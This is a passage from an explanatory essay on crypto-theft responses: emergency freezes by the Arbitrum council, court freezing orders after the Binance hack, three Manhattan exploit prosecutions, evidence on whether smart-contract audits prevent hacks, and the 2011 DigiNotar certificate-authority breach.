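The council used the same method again after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The next day, it moved 8,425 ether and 74.6 million ARB out of an address linked to the theft. Every account numbers its transactions in order. According to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated report that cites the council's notice, the forced transfers used up the next numbers, which invalidated any transactions the thief had already signed with them. At 2 November prices, the transferred funds were worth about $31 million, or half of one per cent of the amount stolen.

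Companies froze far more. Tether and Circle issue the two largest stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar, and both kept the ability to freeze tokens at any address. Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto's Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026) points out that the two companies could intervene only because they had kept a kind of central control that much of the industry set out to abolish. Anyone could watch the rest of the money move across public ledgers in real time, but no one could stop billions of dollars of it.

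Binance also obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from the Abu Dhabi courts in November, as DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto* reported. A freezing order prohibits people from disposing of assets, but a blockchain will still process a thief's payments. The order therefore works only through people and firms that comply to avoid contempt of court. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) lists 18 companies, including Circle, that the court directed to keep about $2.85 billion frozen. Issuers and custodians had wanted a formal legal basis before returning anything.

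On 1 December a judge gave the holders six weeks to hand over the assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). Binance must keep the recovered assets separate while the parties litigate ownership. The ruling also affects the Arbitrum Foundation, but moving the ether and ARB on Arbitrum One still required a vote of token holders. By early December, token holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour of releasing those assets to Binance, above the 150 million needed for a quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

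The people who controlled the code could stop the money within hours but had no recognised authority to decide who owned it. The court had that authority but could reach only money that an identifiable party already controlled. More than half of the $6.3 billion was out of reach of both.

THORChain, by contrast, did not block funds from the theft at the exchange Bitget in September 2026. It is a network for exchanging coins of one blockchain for coins of another without a company in the middle. Its inaction can be defended as equal treatment of every user, which was also the reasoning of Ethereum Classic's supporters. That defence is strongest when a network's operators cannot intervene. Operators who can halt trading but leave it running have made a decision about stolen money, just as Arbitrum's council did, although a less visible one. Whether the operators are unable or unwilling to act,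 the victims have to hope that the coins eventually reach a firm that will obey a court.

### Three prosecutions in Manhattan

As well as recovering money after an exploit, courts decide whether the person who took it committed a crime. The federal court in Manhattan reached different answers in three cases.

In the first case, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in October 2022 from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. Using two accounts, he sold himself a large bet on the price of Mango's own token. He then bought the token heavily on outside exchanges, and its price rose many times over within half an hour. The platform's oracle reported the new price, and the code counted the bet as enormously valuable collateral. Eisenberg borrowed other users' deposits against it and left with the money, and the software permitted every step.

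A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of wire fraud and two commodities offences. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a falsehood important enough to influence the victim, and the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made one to a platform that lent automatically to anyone with collateral.

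The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited a more obscure part of Ethereum, software called MEV-Boost. Since Ethereum gave up mining, computers called validators have taken turns adding blocks. Many validators use MEV-Boost to get ready-made blocks through a relay, a go-between that hides a block's contents until the validator has signed for it. The secrecy matters because traders can make money from the order of trades. The victims ran bots that looked for pending orders, bought just ahead of them, and sold as soon as the orders had pushed up the price.

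In April 2023 the brothers baited these bots with orders for thinly traded tokens. The bots put together trades to buy ahead of those orders. When the brothers' validator had its turn, it sent the relay a signature for an invalid block, and a flaw in the relay made it reveal the real contents anyway. The brothers then published a different block, in which the bots still bought but the brothers sold to them. The bots were left with nearly worthless tokens, and the brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds.

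Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy, including conspiracy to launder money. A jury deadlocked in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her central finding that the government had not proved any material misrepresentation in how the brothers carried out the scheme. Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" and without the safeguards of a regulated market. She wrote that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that this did not make it fraud. She also compared the case with Eisenberg's.

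Prosecutors accused Jonathan Spalletta, a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland, of taking about $53 million from Uranium Finance, a decentralised exchange, by exploiting bugs in its software. The US Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Charged Defrauding Crypto Exchange Over 50 Million Hacks* lists one count of computer fraud, with a maximum sentence of 10 years in prison, and one of money laundering, with a maximum of 20. Officers had already seized cryptocurrency worth about $31 million.

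Before the trial, his lawyers argued that he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*. At the trial they questioned whether the government could show who had been at the keyboard. Jurors then saw chat messages in which he appeared to write, "I did a crypto heist." In closing, the defence challenged the computer fraud count, on which the case depended, by arguing that taking the money had not damaged the exchange, according to Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears*. The jury convicted him on 7 October 2026 after about two hours, Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reported. WCBM's *Maryland Man Convicted of $50M Crypto Heist* (2026) confirms that the convictions were for computer fraud and money laundering.

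| Case | Amount taken | Central charge | What the dispute turned on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg (Mango Markets) | about $110 million | Wire fraud, plus two commodities charges | Whether he told a material falsehood; for the commodities charges, the right district | Jury convicted, 2024; judge overturned, 2025 |
| Peraire-Bueno (MEV-Boost) | about $25 million | Wire fraud | Whether they told a material falsehood | Jury deadlocked, 2025; judge acquitted, 2026 |
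| Spalletta (Uranium Finance) | about $53 million | Computer fraud | Whether he did it, and whether he damaged the exchange | Jury convicted, 2026 |

### Do courts now accept "code is law"?

Some people have read the Peraire-Bueno acquittal as a victory for the bold version of "code is law". This reading has some merit. Two judges in the same courthouse have now noted that a platform had published no rules against taking millions through permitted operations, and ruled in favor of the people who did it, which anyone planning a similar scheme will have noticed.

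I think the narrower reading, that prosecutors charged a crime of deception and couldn't prove the deception, is much better. Clarke limited her opinion to whether the trial evidence supported the charges. She did not decide whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes", and it would be strange for a judge to leave those questions open if she thought the code's permission made the conduct lawful. If permission by code were a complete defence, Spalletta should have had it too, because the exchange's contracts processed his transactions just as Mango's had processed Eisenberg's, but a jury convicted him on a different charge. His verdict carries less weight than a reasoned opinion, since juries don't explain their decisions, and a judge might yet set it aside as Subramanian did with Eisenberg's.

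The acquittal weakens the case for "code is law" in one respect, because Clarke's ruling kept the design of a system separate from the law that applies to its users. Prosecutors had relied on what crypto lawyers call the "honest validator" theory, which treats a validator's departure from expected behaviour as a deception. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, had worried that this would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. If the theory had succeeded, the expectations of some software designers would have become legal duties, and validators could have gone to prison for breaking them.

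The two acquittals show how much depends on ordinary written promises. Mango and MEV-Boost left nearly everything to software, so when the software failed, prosecutors had no stated rule that the defendants had falsely pretended to follow. Terms forbidding price manipulation might have given them one. The DAO's terms left even more to software, which would probably have made a wire fraud case against its attacker hard to win. A computer fraud charge might have had a better chance, but nobody has tested it.

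### The argument over standing emergency powers

Criminal trials come years after the loss. Eisenberg's conviction came a year and a half later, and the brothers' acquittal three and a half years later. Only someone with power over the code can stop stolen money on the day of the theft, and crypto users disagree sharply about whether anyone should have that power.

Supporters mostly argue that a council can act faster than a token-holder vote. Stolen ether can change hands many times before such a vote finishes. During the Kelp affair, Aave's own governance could not adjust its risk settings fast enough, according to Robby Greenfield, who commented under the council's notice. Standing powers also let a council repair faults before anybody exploits them. In October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a bug at 12:23pm, and the fix was in place by 2:30pm, according to the Foundation's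 *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). The following May the council closed a hole in one of the network's governance contracts in under three days, and the Foundation reported that no funds had been at risk. This is a real advantage, because nobody could have repaired The DAO this way.

Supporters of Arbitrum's freeze also made a moral argument. *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) quotes the investor Haseeb Qureshi as saying, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact." Another supporter, known as Mert, thought it would be more dishonourable to have the means of control and pretend otherwise.

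Critics answer that the power has no natural limit. Michael Egorov, who founded the exchange Curve, said that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is not neutral infrastructure. A council that freezes funds stolen by Lazarus could later face a demand to freeze a dissident's. As Greenfield noted, the function the council added to the inbox could impersonate any address, not just a thief's. It is also unclear which victims qualify for help. The council has used the power to seize funds twice in 2026, after thefts of $292 million and $6.3 billion, so Arvicco's old question about whom a smaller victim needs to know is still unanswered.

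An objection that deserves more attention is that nine keys that can move funds from any account on the network are themselves worth stealing. Szabo's vending machine has the same problem, since it is secure only while breaking into it costs more than the till holds. Nine signatures are far harder to obtain than the approval of Kelp's single verifier, but they would also give an attacker access to far more money.

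Capozzalo and Russo suggest a compromise. Networks with and without councils can coexist, provided users are told honestly which kind each one is, and a council should commit in advance to public rules for when it acts. They propose objective triggers, such as a link to a sanctioned group under published tracing standards, followed by a token-holder vote within a fixed period and automatic reversal if the vote fails. Several people who replied to the council's notice wanted similar rules, including those who thought this freeze was right.

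Published criteria would be clearly better than deciding each case afresh, but I'm less sure that the triggers can be objective. The council relied on law enforcement to tell it who controlled the address, and someone would still have to judge the quality of such evidence. Automatic reversal is also risky. If the vote on the Kelp ether had failed, for instance because creditors had frightened voters away, the code would have sent $71 million back to the suspected thieves. Keeping the money locked while an independent panel hears an appeal seems safer, although such a panel would be close to a court.

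Other developers would prefer to slow everything down. After the Binance theft, a service called Unit introduced delays on all deposits and withdrawals, and Aave users asked for limits on how much money can flow out at once. The fund manager Tian Zeng told Claims Journal that he would like settlement to take about an hour. Rules like these apply to everyone and give nobody the power to single out an account. But they make honest users wait, and they help only if somebody is watching and has the authority to act before the delay ends. Tarun Chitra, head of the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, added that banks are a poor model in this respect because many have ageing software and nobody on duty around the clock.

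## What smart-contract audits prevent and what they miss

A smart-contract audit is a paid expert review of a contract's code, usually done before launch. It is meant to find flaws before a thief does, whereas emergency councils and courts respond after a theft. Audits are the closest thing most crypto services have to a safety inspection. Because blockchain thefts are public, researchers can check fairly well whether audits work.

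### From scope to final report

The developers choose the auditor and pay a fixed fee, which normally doesn't depend on what the auditor finds. The two sides first agree which contracts the auditor will review, and in which version. Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Smart Contracts*, describe the steps that usually follow:

1. The auditors read the code, looking for known kinds of flaw and checking that it does what the developers intended.
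2. They scan it with software that searches for common mistakes without running the program (static analysis).
3. They run it in a test environment and watch how it behaves (dynamic analysis).
4. They look for ways to profit by manipulating it, for instance through the way a lending service values collateral (economic analysis).
5. The developers fix what the auditors found, and the auditors test again, sometimes several times.

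An audit typically takes two to four weeks, though it can take months. The final report lists the flaws by severity and notes what the developers did about each one. It doesn't give the kind of overall opinion that a company's financial auditor signs.

Financial auditors need a licence, must be independent of their clients and follow standards that regulators enforce. Smart-contract auditors have no licence and no generally accepted standard, so two firms can both sell an "audit" and do very different amounts of work. The market grew from a handful of firms in 2020 to more than a hundred by August 2025. In March 2025 David Sacks, the White House's crypto adviser, said that audit standards for crypto were well overdue.

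Developers also have financial reasons to want an audit. Landsman and colleagues review earlier research which found that a project's token tends to rise in price when the project announces an audit, and that audited services attract more deposits. An auditor paid a fixed fee has no reason to invent problems, but also earns nothing extra for another week of searching, and the customer may be happy with a short list of bugs.

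### Bug bounties and audit contests

In a bug bounty, developers pay researchers anywhere in the world for reporting vulnerabilities, from a few hundred dollars for a minor flaw to seven figures for a critical one. On Immunefi, one of the two main platforms, the programmes run continuously and cover the live system. The other, Code4rena, runs contests in which researchers examine the same code for a short period and share a prize pool. Much of the pool goes back to the developers if nobody finds a serious flaw. Code4rena advertises an average of 70 researchers per contest, compared with perhaps two to four people on an ordinary audit team. It also advertises more than 950 high-severity findings from about 280 contests.

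Paying researchers by result also has drawbacks. They go after the flaws that pay most and tend to neglect minor ones and weaknesses in the overall design, and nobody is obliged to examine the code at all. Some people who discover how to take $100 million out of a contract might also be tempted to steal it rather than accept a legal $1 million reward.

Most developers use audit firms and bounties at different times. Firms carry out 91% of pre-launch reviews, and bounty hunters carry out 77% of post-launch reviews.

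### Do audited protocols suffer fewer hacks?

The best evidence comes from the same study, which Landsman and colleagues last revised in October 2025. They compiled a list of more than 300 breaches and collected nearly 10,000 audit reports from more than a hundred firms and bounty programmes. They linked the reports to protocols, which are online financial services that each run on anything from one smart contract to thousands. Their main sample contains 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of these protocols had hired an auditor before launch, and 4% were hacked within six months of launch.

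In the simplest comparison, adjusted for size, type of business and several other traits, the odds of a hack were about 36% higher for audited protocols than for unaudited ones. For customers of the biggest audit firms, they were 45% higher.

Audits are unlikely to cause hacks. Developers of risky services are more likely to buy an audit. About 25% of audited protocols relied on an oracle for prices or other outside data, compared with 12% of unaudited ones, and about 34% ran on several blockchains, compared with 16%. Audited protocols also held more money, which attracts thieves. The invented figures below show how these differences can make audits look harmful even if an audit halves every protocol's risk of a hack.

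| Type of protocol | Audited | Hacks among audited | Unaudited | Hacks among unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Complex | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

Audited protocols do better than unaudited ones of similar complexity. They do worse overall because most of them are complex, and complex protocols do worse than simple ones.

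One remedy is to compare similar protocols, as Landsman and colleagues did by matching each of 1,425 audited protocols with an unaudited one that had similar characteristics. This is like comparing within the rows of the table and ignoring the total. The extra risk for audited protocols shrank to about 16% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from odds about 18% lower for audited protocols to odds about 62% higher, so audits may still reduce the risk modestly but are unlikely to halve it. However, matching can balance only characteristics that researchers can see, such as size or the use of an oracle. Developers may have hired an auditor because they knew their code was weak, and matching can't correct for that.

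An instrumental variable can, in principle, get around that problem. Researchers look for an event that led some developers to buy an audit for reasons unrelated to the risk in their code, then check whether those protocols suffered fewer hacks. In August 2022 the FBI advised crypto investors to check whether a service had undergone an independent code audit. Landsman and colleagues expected this advice to matter most for protocols that token holders govern by vote, since those investors can press for an audit. Audits among these protocols rose by about 11 percentage points, but the study found no sign that the extra audits made them safer. However, the standard error of the estimated effect on safety is four times as large as the estimate itself, so the test could easily have missed a real benefit.

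The results are more favorable for "top-tier" auditors. Landsman and colleagues estimate that hiring one lowers the likelihood of a hack. A firm counts as top-tier if its market share over the previous six months was among the three largest, so the label reflects size rather than any measure of quality. The estimate uses the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as an instrument. Developers with a public code repository on GitHub were well placed to use ChatGPT to check their own code, and they hired top-tier auditors much less often after its release. A second instrument, based on differences between the blockchains that protocols used, gave a similar result.

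The ChatGPT method works only if ChatGPT affected hacks solely by changing which auditor people hired, which is hard to believe. If ChatGPT also helped attackers find flaws in public repositories, the extra hacks would be wrongly attributed to the lack of a top-tier audit. If it mostly helped developers, the method would understate the auditors' benefit. A different correction, which compared audited protocols only with one another, found no advantage for the top tier. The paper describes the reduction in losses under the ChatGPT method as significant, but its table shows an estimate barely larger than the standard error.

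The study follows each protocol month by month and finds fewer hacks and smaller losses after a bounty programme begins. Timing may explain part of this, because nearly 80% of hacks happen within six months of launch and most bounties start later, when the risk is already lower. Many developers also start a bounty just after a hack, so the comparison is partly between the month of the hack and the quieter months that followed. The instrumental-variable estimate is that bounties reduce the chance of a hack by 28 percentage points, which is hard to take literally when only 4% of protocols were hacked in their first six months.

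Users should put very little weight on the mere fact that a protocol has been audited. Bug bounties and audits by large firms probably help, but the evidence for them is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

### Where the losses came from

Early research suggests that automated tools catch only a small share of the flaws attackers exploit. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five tools on contracts that had been robbed in 127 attacks, with losses of $2.3 billion. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, which accounted for $149 million. All 11 involved re-entrancy, the kind of bug used to rob The DAO. Missing logic or missing checks caused 42 attacks and manipulated prices caused another 29, but none of the tools could detect either kind. A missing check is harder for a tool to detect than re-entrancy because it leaves no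 recognisable pattern in the code. Most of the auditors surveyed for the study spent no more than a fifth of their time on security tools, so they had to find the harder flaws themselves.

CoinGecko's *2026 State of Crypto Security Report* (2026) puts losses since the start of 2025 at $3.63 billion and finds that roughly 60% of the exploited platforms had completed an independent audit. Crowdfund Insider's *Bitcoin and Crypto Security Losses Hit $3.63 Billion* gives the count as 147 of the 245 platforms attacked between January 2025 and July 2026, and attributes 88% of the losses to the audited platforms.

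These numbers are weaker evidence against audits than they seem. The 60% is informative only when compared with the share of unattacked platforms that were audited, and in Landsman and colleagues' sample nearly half of all protocols had an audit at launch. The 88% depends heavily on one theft, of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Bybit must be among the platforms counted as audited, because otherwise the share could not exceed about 61%. Bybit's attackers got in through a signing service that another organisation ran.

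CoinGecko found that most attacks fell outside what auditors normally review. Crowdfund Insider reports that about 11% of incidents exploited a contract flaw within the audit's scope, at a cost of $396 million. dev.ua's *Crypto platforms lost $3.63 billion due to cyberattacks* gives the same 11% as a share of attacks on audited projects only. Auditors therefore clearly failed either about 27 or about 16 times in 19 months, depending on which report is correct.

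An audit covers only one version of the code, and developers keep adding features afterward. Fixes can also introduce flaws. Hacken's *Q1 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) states that in one of every three reviews of fixes, the fix had introduced a new flaw of medium severity. Slock.it's repair of The DAO would also have failed. Centrifuge, a company that puts conventional financial assets on blockchains, keeps its core contracts identical and unchangeable on nine blockchains so that its 27 past reviews still apply. Only a thin outer layer varies and needs a new audit. But code that never changes can also become dangerous. In January 2026 a thief took $26.4 million from Truebit by exploiting an arithmetic error in a contract about five years old. Newer versions of the programming language prevent this kind of error by default.

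**Economic design.** The lending service Venus had used five audit firms. An attacker spent nine months quietly accumulating a token called THE, until the position reached 84% of the maximum Venus would accept. The attacker then sent tokens straight to the contract, which bypassed the limit and inflated the exchange rate Venus used to 3.81 times its proper level. Developers had known about this type of attack since 2022, and it had hit Venus's service on another blockchain 13 months earlier. This failure is harder to excuse than most because audits are supposed to include economic analysis.

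A contract without bugs can still lend too much money if its price feed, called an oracle, reports a false price, as happened at Mango Markets. Hacken counts five such thefts in the first quarter of 2026, totaling $20.7 million. An auditor can check how a contract reads a price and whether it compares several sources, but cannot know how easy the token's price will be to manipulate a year later.

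**Stolen keys.** Resolv, which issues a dollar-linked token called USR, had been through 18 audits. In March 2026 an attacker broke into its cloud account and got the key that authorised new tokens. The attacker deposited about $200,000, created 80 million USR and got away with roughly $25 million. Hacken notes that the contracts functioned exactly as designed, but thinks a cap on new tokens would have kept the loss to a fraction of this. An auditor could have recommended such a cap. Reviewing the contracts would not have helped Step Finance, which lost $40 million in January after thieves posing as investors set up a video call, complained about the sound and persuaded executives to install a "fix" that was malware.

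Smart-contract audits can miss attacks on components outside their scope. Attackers compromised the service that displayed transactions to Bybit's employees, who then signed a different transaction from the one on their screens. In March 2026, attackers redirected the web address of the lending protocol Compound to a copy of the site that they had registered a day earlier. Compound's several audits covered its contracts but not its website.

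Code flaws are still the most common way for attackers to get in, but they now account for a fairly small share of the money lost. CertiK's *Hack3d H1 2026 Report* (2026) attributes 204 incidents and about $152 million in losses to code flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with 33 incidents and about $445 million for compromised wallets. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributes 44 of the second quarter's 67 incidents to contract exploits, but only about 11% of the losses.

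CertiK and Hacken both sell audits, and Hacken also argues in its reports for continuous monitoring, so some caution is sensible. Hacken's comparison of audited and unaudited victims is particularly weak. Hacken reports an average loss of $6.3 million for six audited projects and $4.3 million for four unaudited ones, but it doesn't know whether the other 18 victims had an audit. It also names Resolv among the six, although it lists that theft under stolen keys in its loss totals.

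### Why a missed flaw costs the auditor so little

An auditor that misses a flaw loses business, but only briefly. Landsman and colleagues found that a top-tier firm's market share fell by about 4 percentage points in the three months after a hack of a protocol it had audited. These firms each hold about 20% of the market on average, so the drop is roughly a fifth of their business. The researchers detected no loss at six or twelve months.

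One reason is that hacks increase demand for well-known auditors. After a breach, developers who had used a small firm, or none, tend to move to a top-tier one. New protocols that rely on oracles tend to do the same after well-publicised thefts elsewhere. The biggest firms therefore gain customers when audits fail to prevent hacks, including some audits of their own.

Publicity also seems to affect which auditors customers choose. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken had all audited Poly Network before a hacker took more than $600 million from it in August 2021. CertiK published a technical explanation within 48 hours, and its share of new protocols dropped from about 35% to 25% and then recovered. PeckShield posted live updates on Twitter, and its share recovered only partly. Hacken mostly reassured its clients in private, and its share fell from 15–20% to under 5%. Evidence from three firms is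 only suggestive, but customers seem to have judged the auditors more on how they handled the hack than on having missed the flaw.

Legal liability doesn't make up for what audits miss. Financial auditors work under well-defined liability rules, but smart-contract auditors have nothing comparable. The developer hires the auditor, so depositors who relied on the report usually have no contract with the audit firm and would need another legal basis for a claim. Users can look for insurance, but little is available. According to Crowdfund Insider, active cover at the leading on-chain insurers fell from $163.2 million to $130.2 million even as attacks increased, and by August 2026 five of nine such insurers had closed or changed business. Policies often exclude losses from stolen keys. Several exchanges have set up their own protection funds, but customers then have to rely on the exchange.

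### The bugs that nobody counts

Auditors can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that a list of hacks includes only the flaws that went unfixed. Nobody keeps a list of the thefts that auditors prevented by finding bugs in time.

Audit firms' own records suggest that audits catch many serious flaws. Zellic (2025) reported finding 58 flaws of medium severity or worse, 16 of them critical, in its 36 audits in May of that year. Hacken's audits of financial protocols in early 2026 found an average of 1.7 critical or high-severity flaws each. Hacken also states that 47% of all its findings were that serious, but this cannot be right, because the same report gives more than 20 findings per audit for these protocols. The figure is probably the share of projects with at least one such flaw. Some of the flaws these audits found would surely have cost somebody a lot of money.

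It is much less clear how many thefts audits prevent. Chaliasos and colleagues cite a survey of 23,000 contracts that academic papers had reported as vulnerable, of which attackers had exploited only about 2%. Many of those warnings were probably false alarms, and auditors check their findings more carefully than a scanning tool does, but finding a bug still doesn't necessarily prevent a theft.

The defence also has to explain why Landsman and colleagues didn't find fewer hacks among audited protocols. The best explanation is that their measure includes attacks on infrastructure as well as flaws in contracts. If audits remove coding errors and thieves then target keys instead, the total number of hacks may hardly change even though the audited code has improved. The pattern of losses in 2026 fits this account. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026), using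 Immunefi's figures, also reports that losses from decentralised finance exploits fell from $2.62 billion at the 2022 peak to $680 million, which is consistent with it. But Immunefi sells bounties, and losses also depend on the amount and value of the assets the contracts hold.

### AI tools on both sides

AI models have made it much cheaper to check code. Landsman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on smart-contract bugs and concluded that the models could add substantially to a developer's own checks. They also found that developers of open-source protocols submitted noticeably less code on days when ChatGPT went down.

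Some audit firms now offer such tools. In October 2025 Zellic was promoting one called V12, mainly to teams with little money that might otherwise buy a poor audit. Zellic maintained that the best human auditors were still far better than the best AI systems, but it has an interest in that being true, and models have improved a great deal in the year since.

The clearest gain from AI review is that a team can run it after every change, which isn't practical with a firm that takes weeks, so it helps with code that changes after the audit. It may also help a good deal with ordinary coding mistakes, which made up 13 of the 16 critical flaws in Zellic's May figures. It wouldn't have stopped the thefts at Step Finance or Bybit, because the contracts weren't the problem.

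Attackers have the same AI models. Traders Union reports that Immunefi's founder, Mitchell Amador, believes AI has greatly expanded what attackers can do and made projects harder to secure. Immunefi counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, more than in any earlier half-year, but the money lost was less than half the amount a year earlier. Cheap automated searches for small targets would produce this pattern, though other causes could too. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid expects AI-related exploits to increase.

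Old contracts are probably the most exposed. Their code is often public, some still hold money, and a search for flaws that once took an expert several days may now cost very little. If the developers can't change a contract, a researcher who finds a flaw before an attacker does can only warn people to take their money out.

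## How certificate authorities failed: DigiNotar and the incentives behind it

Smart-contract auditors have no licences or agreed standards, and the obvious remedy of introducing both may not prevent failures. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' public keys, already had to pass audits against published standards, and in the Netherlands a regulator supervised part of their work. In 2011 an intruder nevertheless took control of the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Somebody then used one of its false certificates to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

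### What a browser checks

When a user types the address of a secure site, such as Gmail, the browser and the site go through roughly these steps:

1. The site's server sends a certificate, a small file containing the site's name, its public key, an expiry date and the digital signature of a certificate authority.
2. The browser checks the signature. It usually comes from an intermediate authority, whose own certificate carries a signature from a higher one. The browser follows this chain up to a "root" certificate on a list that came with the browser or operating system.
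3. The browser checks that the name matches the address and that the certificate hasn't expired. It may also ask the authority whether it has revoked (cancelled) the certificate.
4. The server proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two sides agree on a temporary key for encrypting everything that follows.

An impostor who copies Gmail's certificate fails at the fourth step, because the private key never leaves Google. But the impostor can pass all four steps by persuading or forcing an authority to sign a new certificate that pairs Google's name with the impostor's own public key.

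Browser and operating-system makers decide who goes on the list through their root programmes. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) put the number of companies issuing certificates in the hundreds. Microsoft's list had 347 active root certificates in November 2018 (Serrano, Hadan and Camp, *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*), although one organisation can own several.

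In 2011 a browser would normally accept a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. Suppose there are 100 authorities, and each has a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and any one of them would let an attacker obtain a certificate for any site. A bank that buys from the most careful authority still faces that 63% risk, because the attacker doesn't have to use the bank's supplier. If 99 authorities became perfectly secure and the last had a 20% chance of a break-in, every site would face a 20% risk.

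Most of this risk brings users no benefit. Serrano and colleagues cite earlier research that found browsers trust a huge number of authorities, but the sites people visit use very few of them.

### The break-in

DigiNotar started in 1998 as a joint venture of Dutch notaries. It sold certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures, and for government services such as vehicle and property registration.

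DigiNotar's physical security was impressive. To reach the main servers, staff went through a pair of interlocking doors with electronic cards, then used a hand scanner and a PIN. The keys for signing certificates were in a hardware security module, and activating them required a smartcard and another PIN. *Black Tulip*, the final report by the security company Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructs how an intruder got in over the network. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and spent the next two weeks moving through the office network. By 1 July, they had reached the supposedly isolated segment that held the certificate servers by tunnelling through machines they already controlled.

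All of DigiNotar's certificate servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single username and password gave access to all of them. Fox-IT called the password "not very strong" in its interim report, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. It also found outdated software on the web servers, no antivirus protection on the machines it examined, and no secure central record of network activity.

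The intruder could sign certificates without stealing the signing keys. Some of the servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which suggests that staff had left keys active in the hardware module. Anyone who controlled such a server could use the module to produce signatures. The first false certificate dates from 10 July and the last known one from 20 July. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates, in the names of Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA, Mossad and several rival certificate authorities, among others.

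### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken daily test that compared issued certificates with office records. The next day they found a message from the intruder. They revoked the false certificates they could find and hired a security firm. By the end of July they thought they had contained the incident, even though they had noticed that somebody in Iran had checked the status of one of the false certificates.

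The company kept this to itself, although its contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the agency that ran the government's certificate system. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, blames this concealment for the very late discovery that certificates had become unreliable.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate covering all of Google's web addresses. From 4 August, many people in Iran who tried to reach Google reached an impostor's server instead. The attackers probably did this by planting false entries in the servers that translate website names into network addresses. Many browsers checked with DigiNotar whether the certificate was still valid. Its server returned "good" 654,313 times, to 298,140 network addresses, because it gave that response for any certificate not on its list of revoked ones. About 95% of the requests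 came from Iran. The number of victims is uncertain, since several people can share a network address and some older browsers never checked. The attackers could probably read people's email and collect their passwords, and anyone who controls a mailbox can also reset the passwords of accounts linked to it.

On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome would not open the site. Chrome had an extra check for Google's own sites, known as pinning, which rejected a certificate that the standard checks would have accepted. The discovery depended partly on luck, because the attackers had chosen a target whose owner also made a popular browser. The same attack on a bank in Tehran might have continued for much longer. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on the evening of 29 August, 41 days after its staff had found the first false certificates.

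### Removal and the government takeover

DigiNotar at first reported only a "couple dozen" false certificates, according to Securelist, and browser makers initially did not block its government certificates. On 2 September DigiNotar told the government's computer emergency team that, according to Fox-IT's preliminary findings, the intruder had also breached the server that managed the government certificates. Nobody could separate the genuine certificates from the false ones, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which the certificate servers stored on their own disks, and because a false certificate might have the same serial number and dates as a genuine one.

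The government publicly withdrew its trust the next day, and most browser makers that hadn't yet removed DigiNotar then did so. Officials also took over management of the company's certificate business by agreement with its owner, though Dirkx describes the legal basis for this as not fully settled. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

These measures were fast and severe, but they hurt DigiNotar's customers. The government had no record of how many certificates its own departments used or what they used them for, so it persuaded Microsoft to wait a week before releasing the Dutch version of the update that would block them. Organisations of notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their signature certificates working until replacements arrived, and lost. The district court, Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), upheld the regulator's decision to end DigiNotar's registration without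 giving it time to recover.

### The audits DigiNotar had passed

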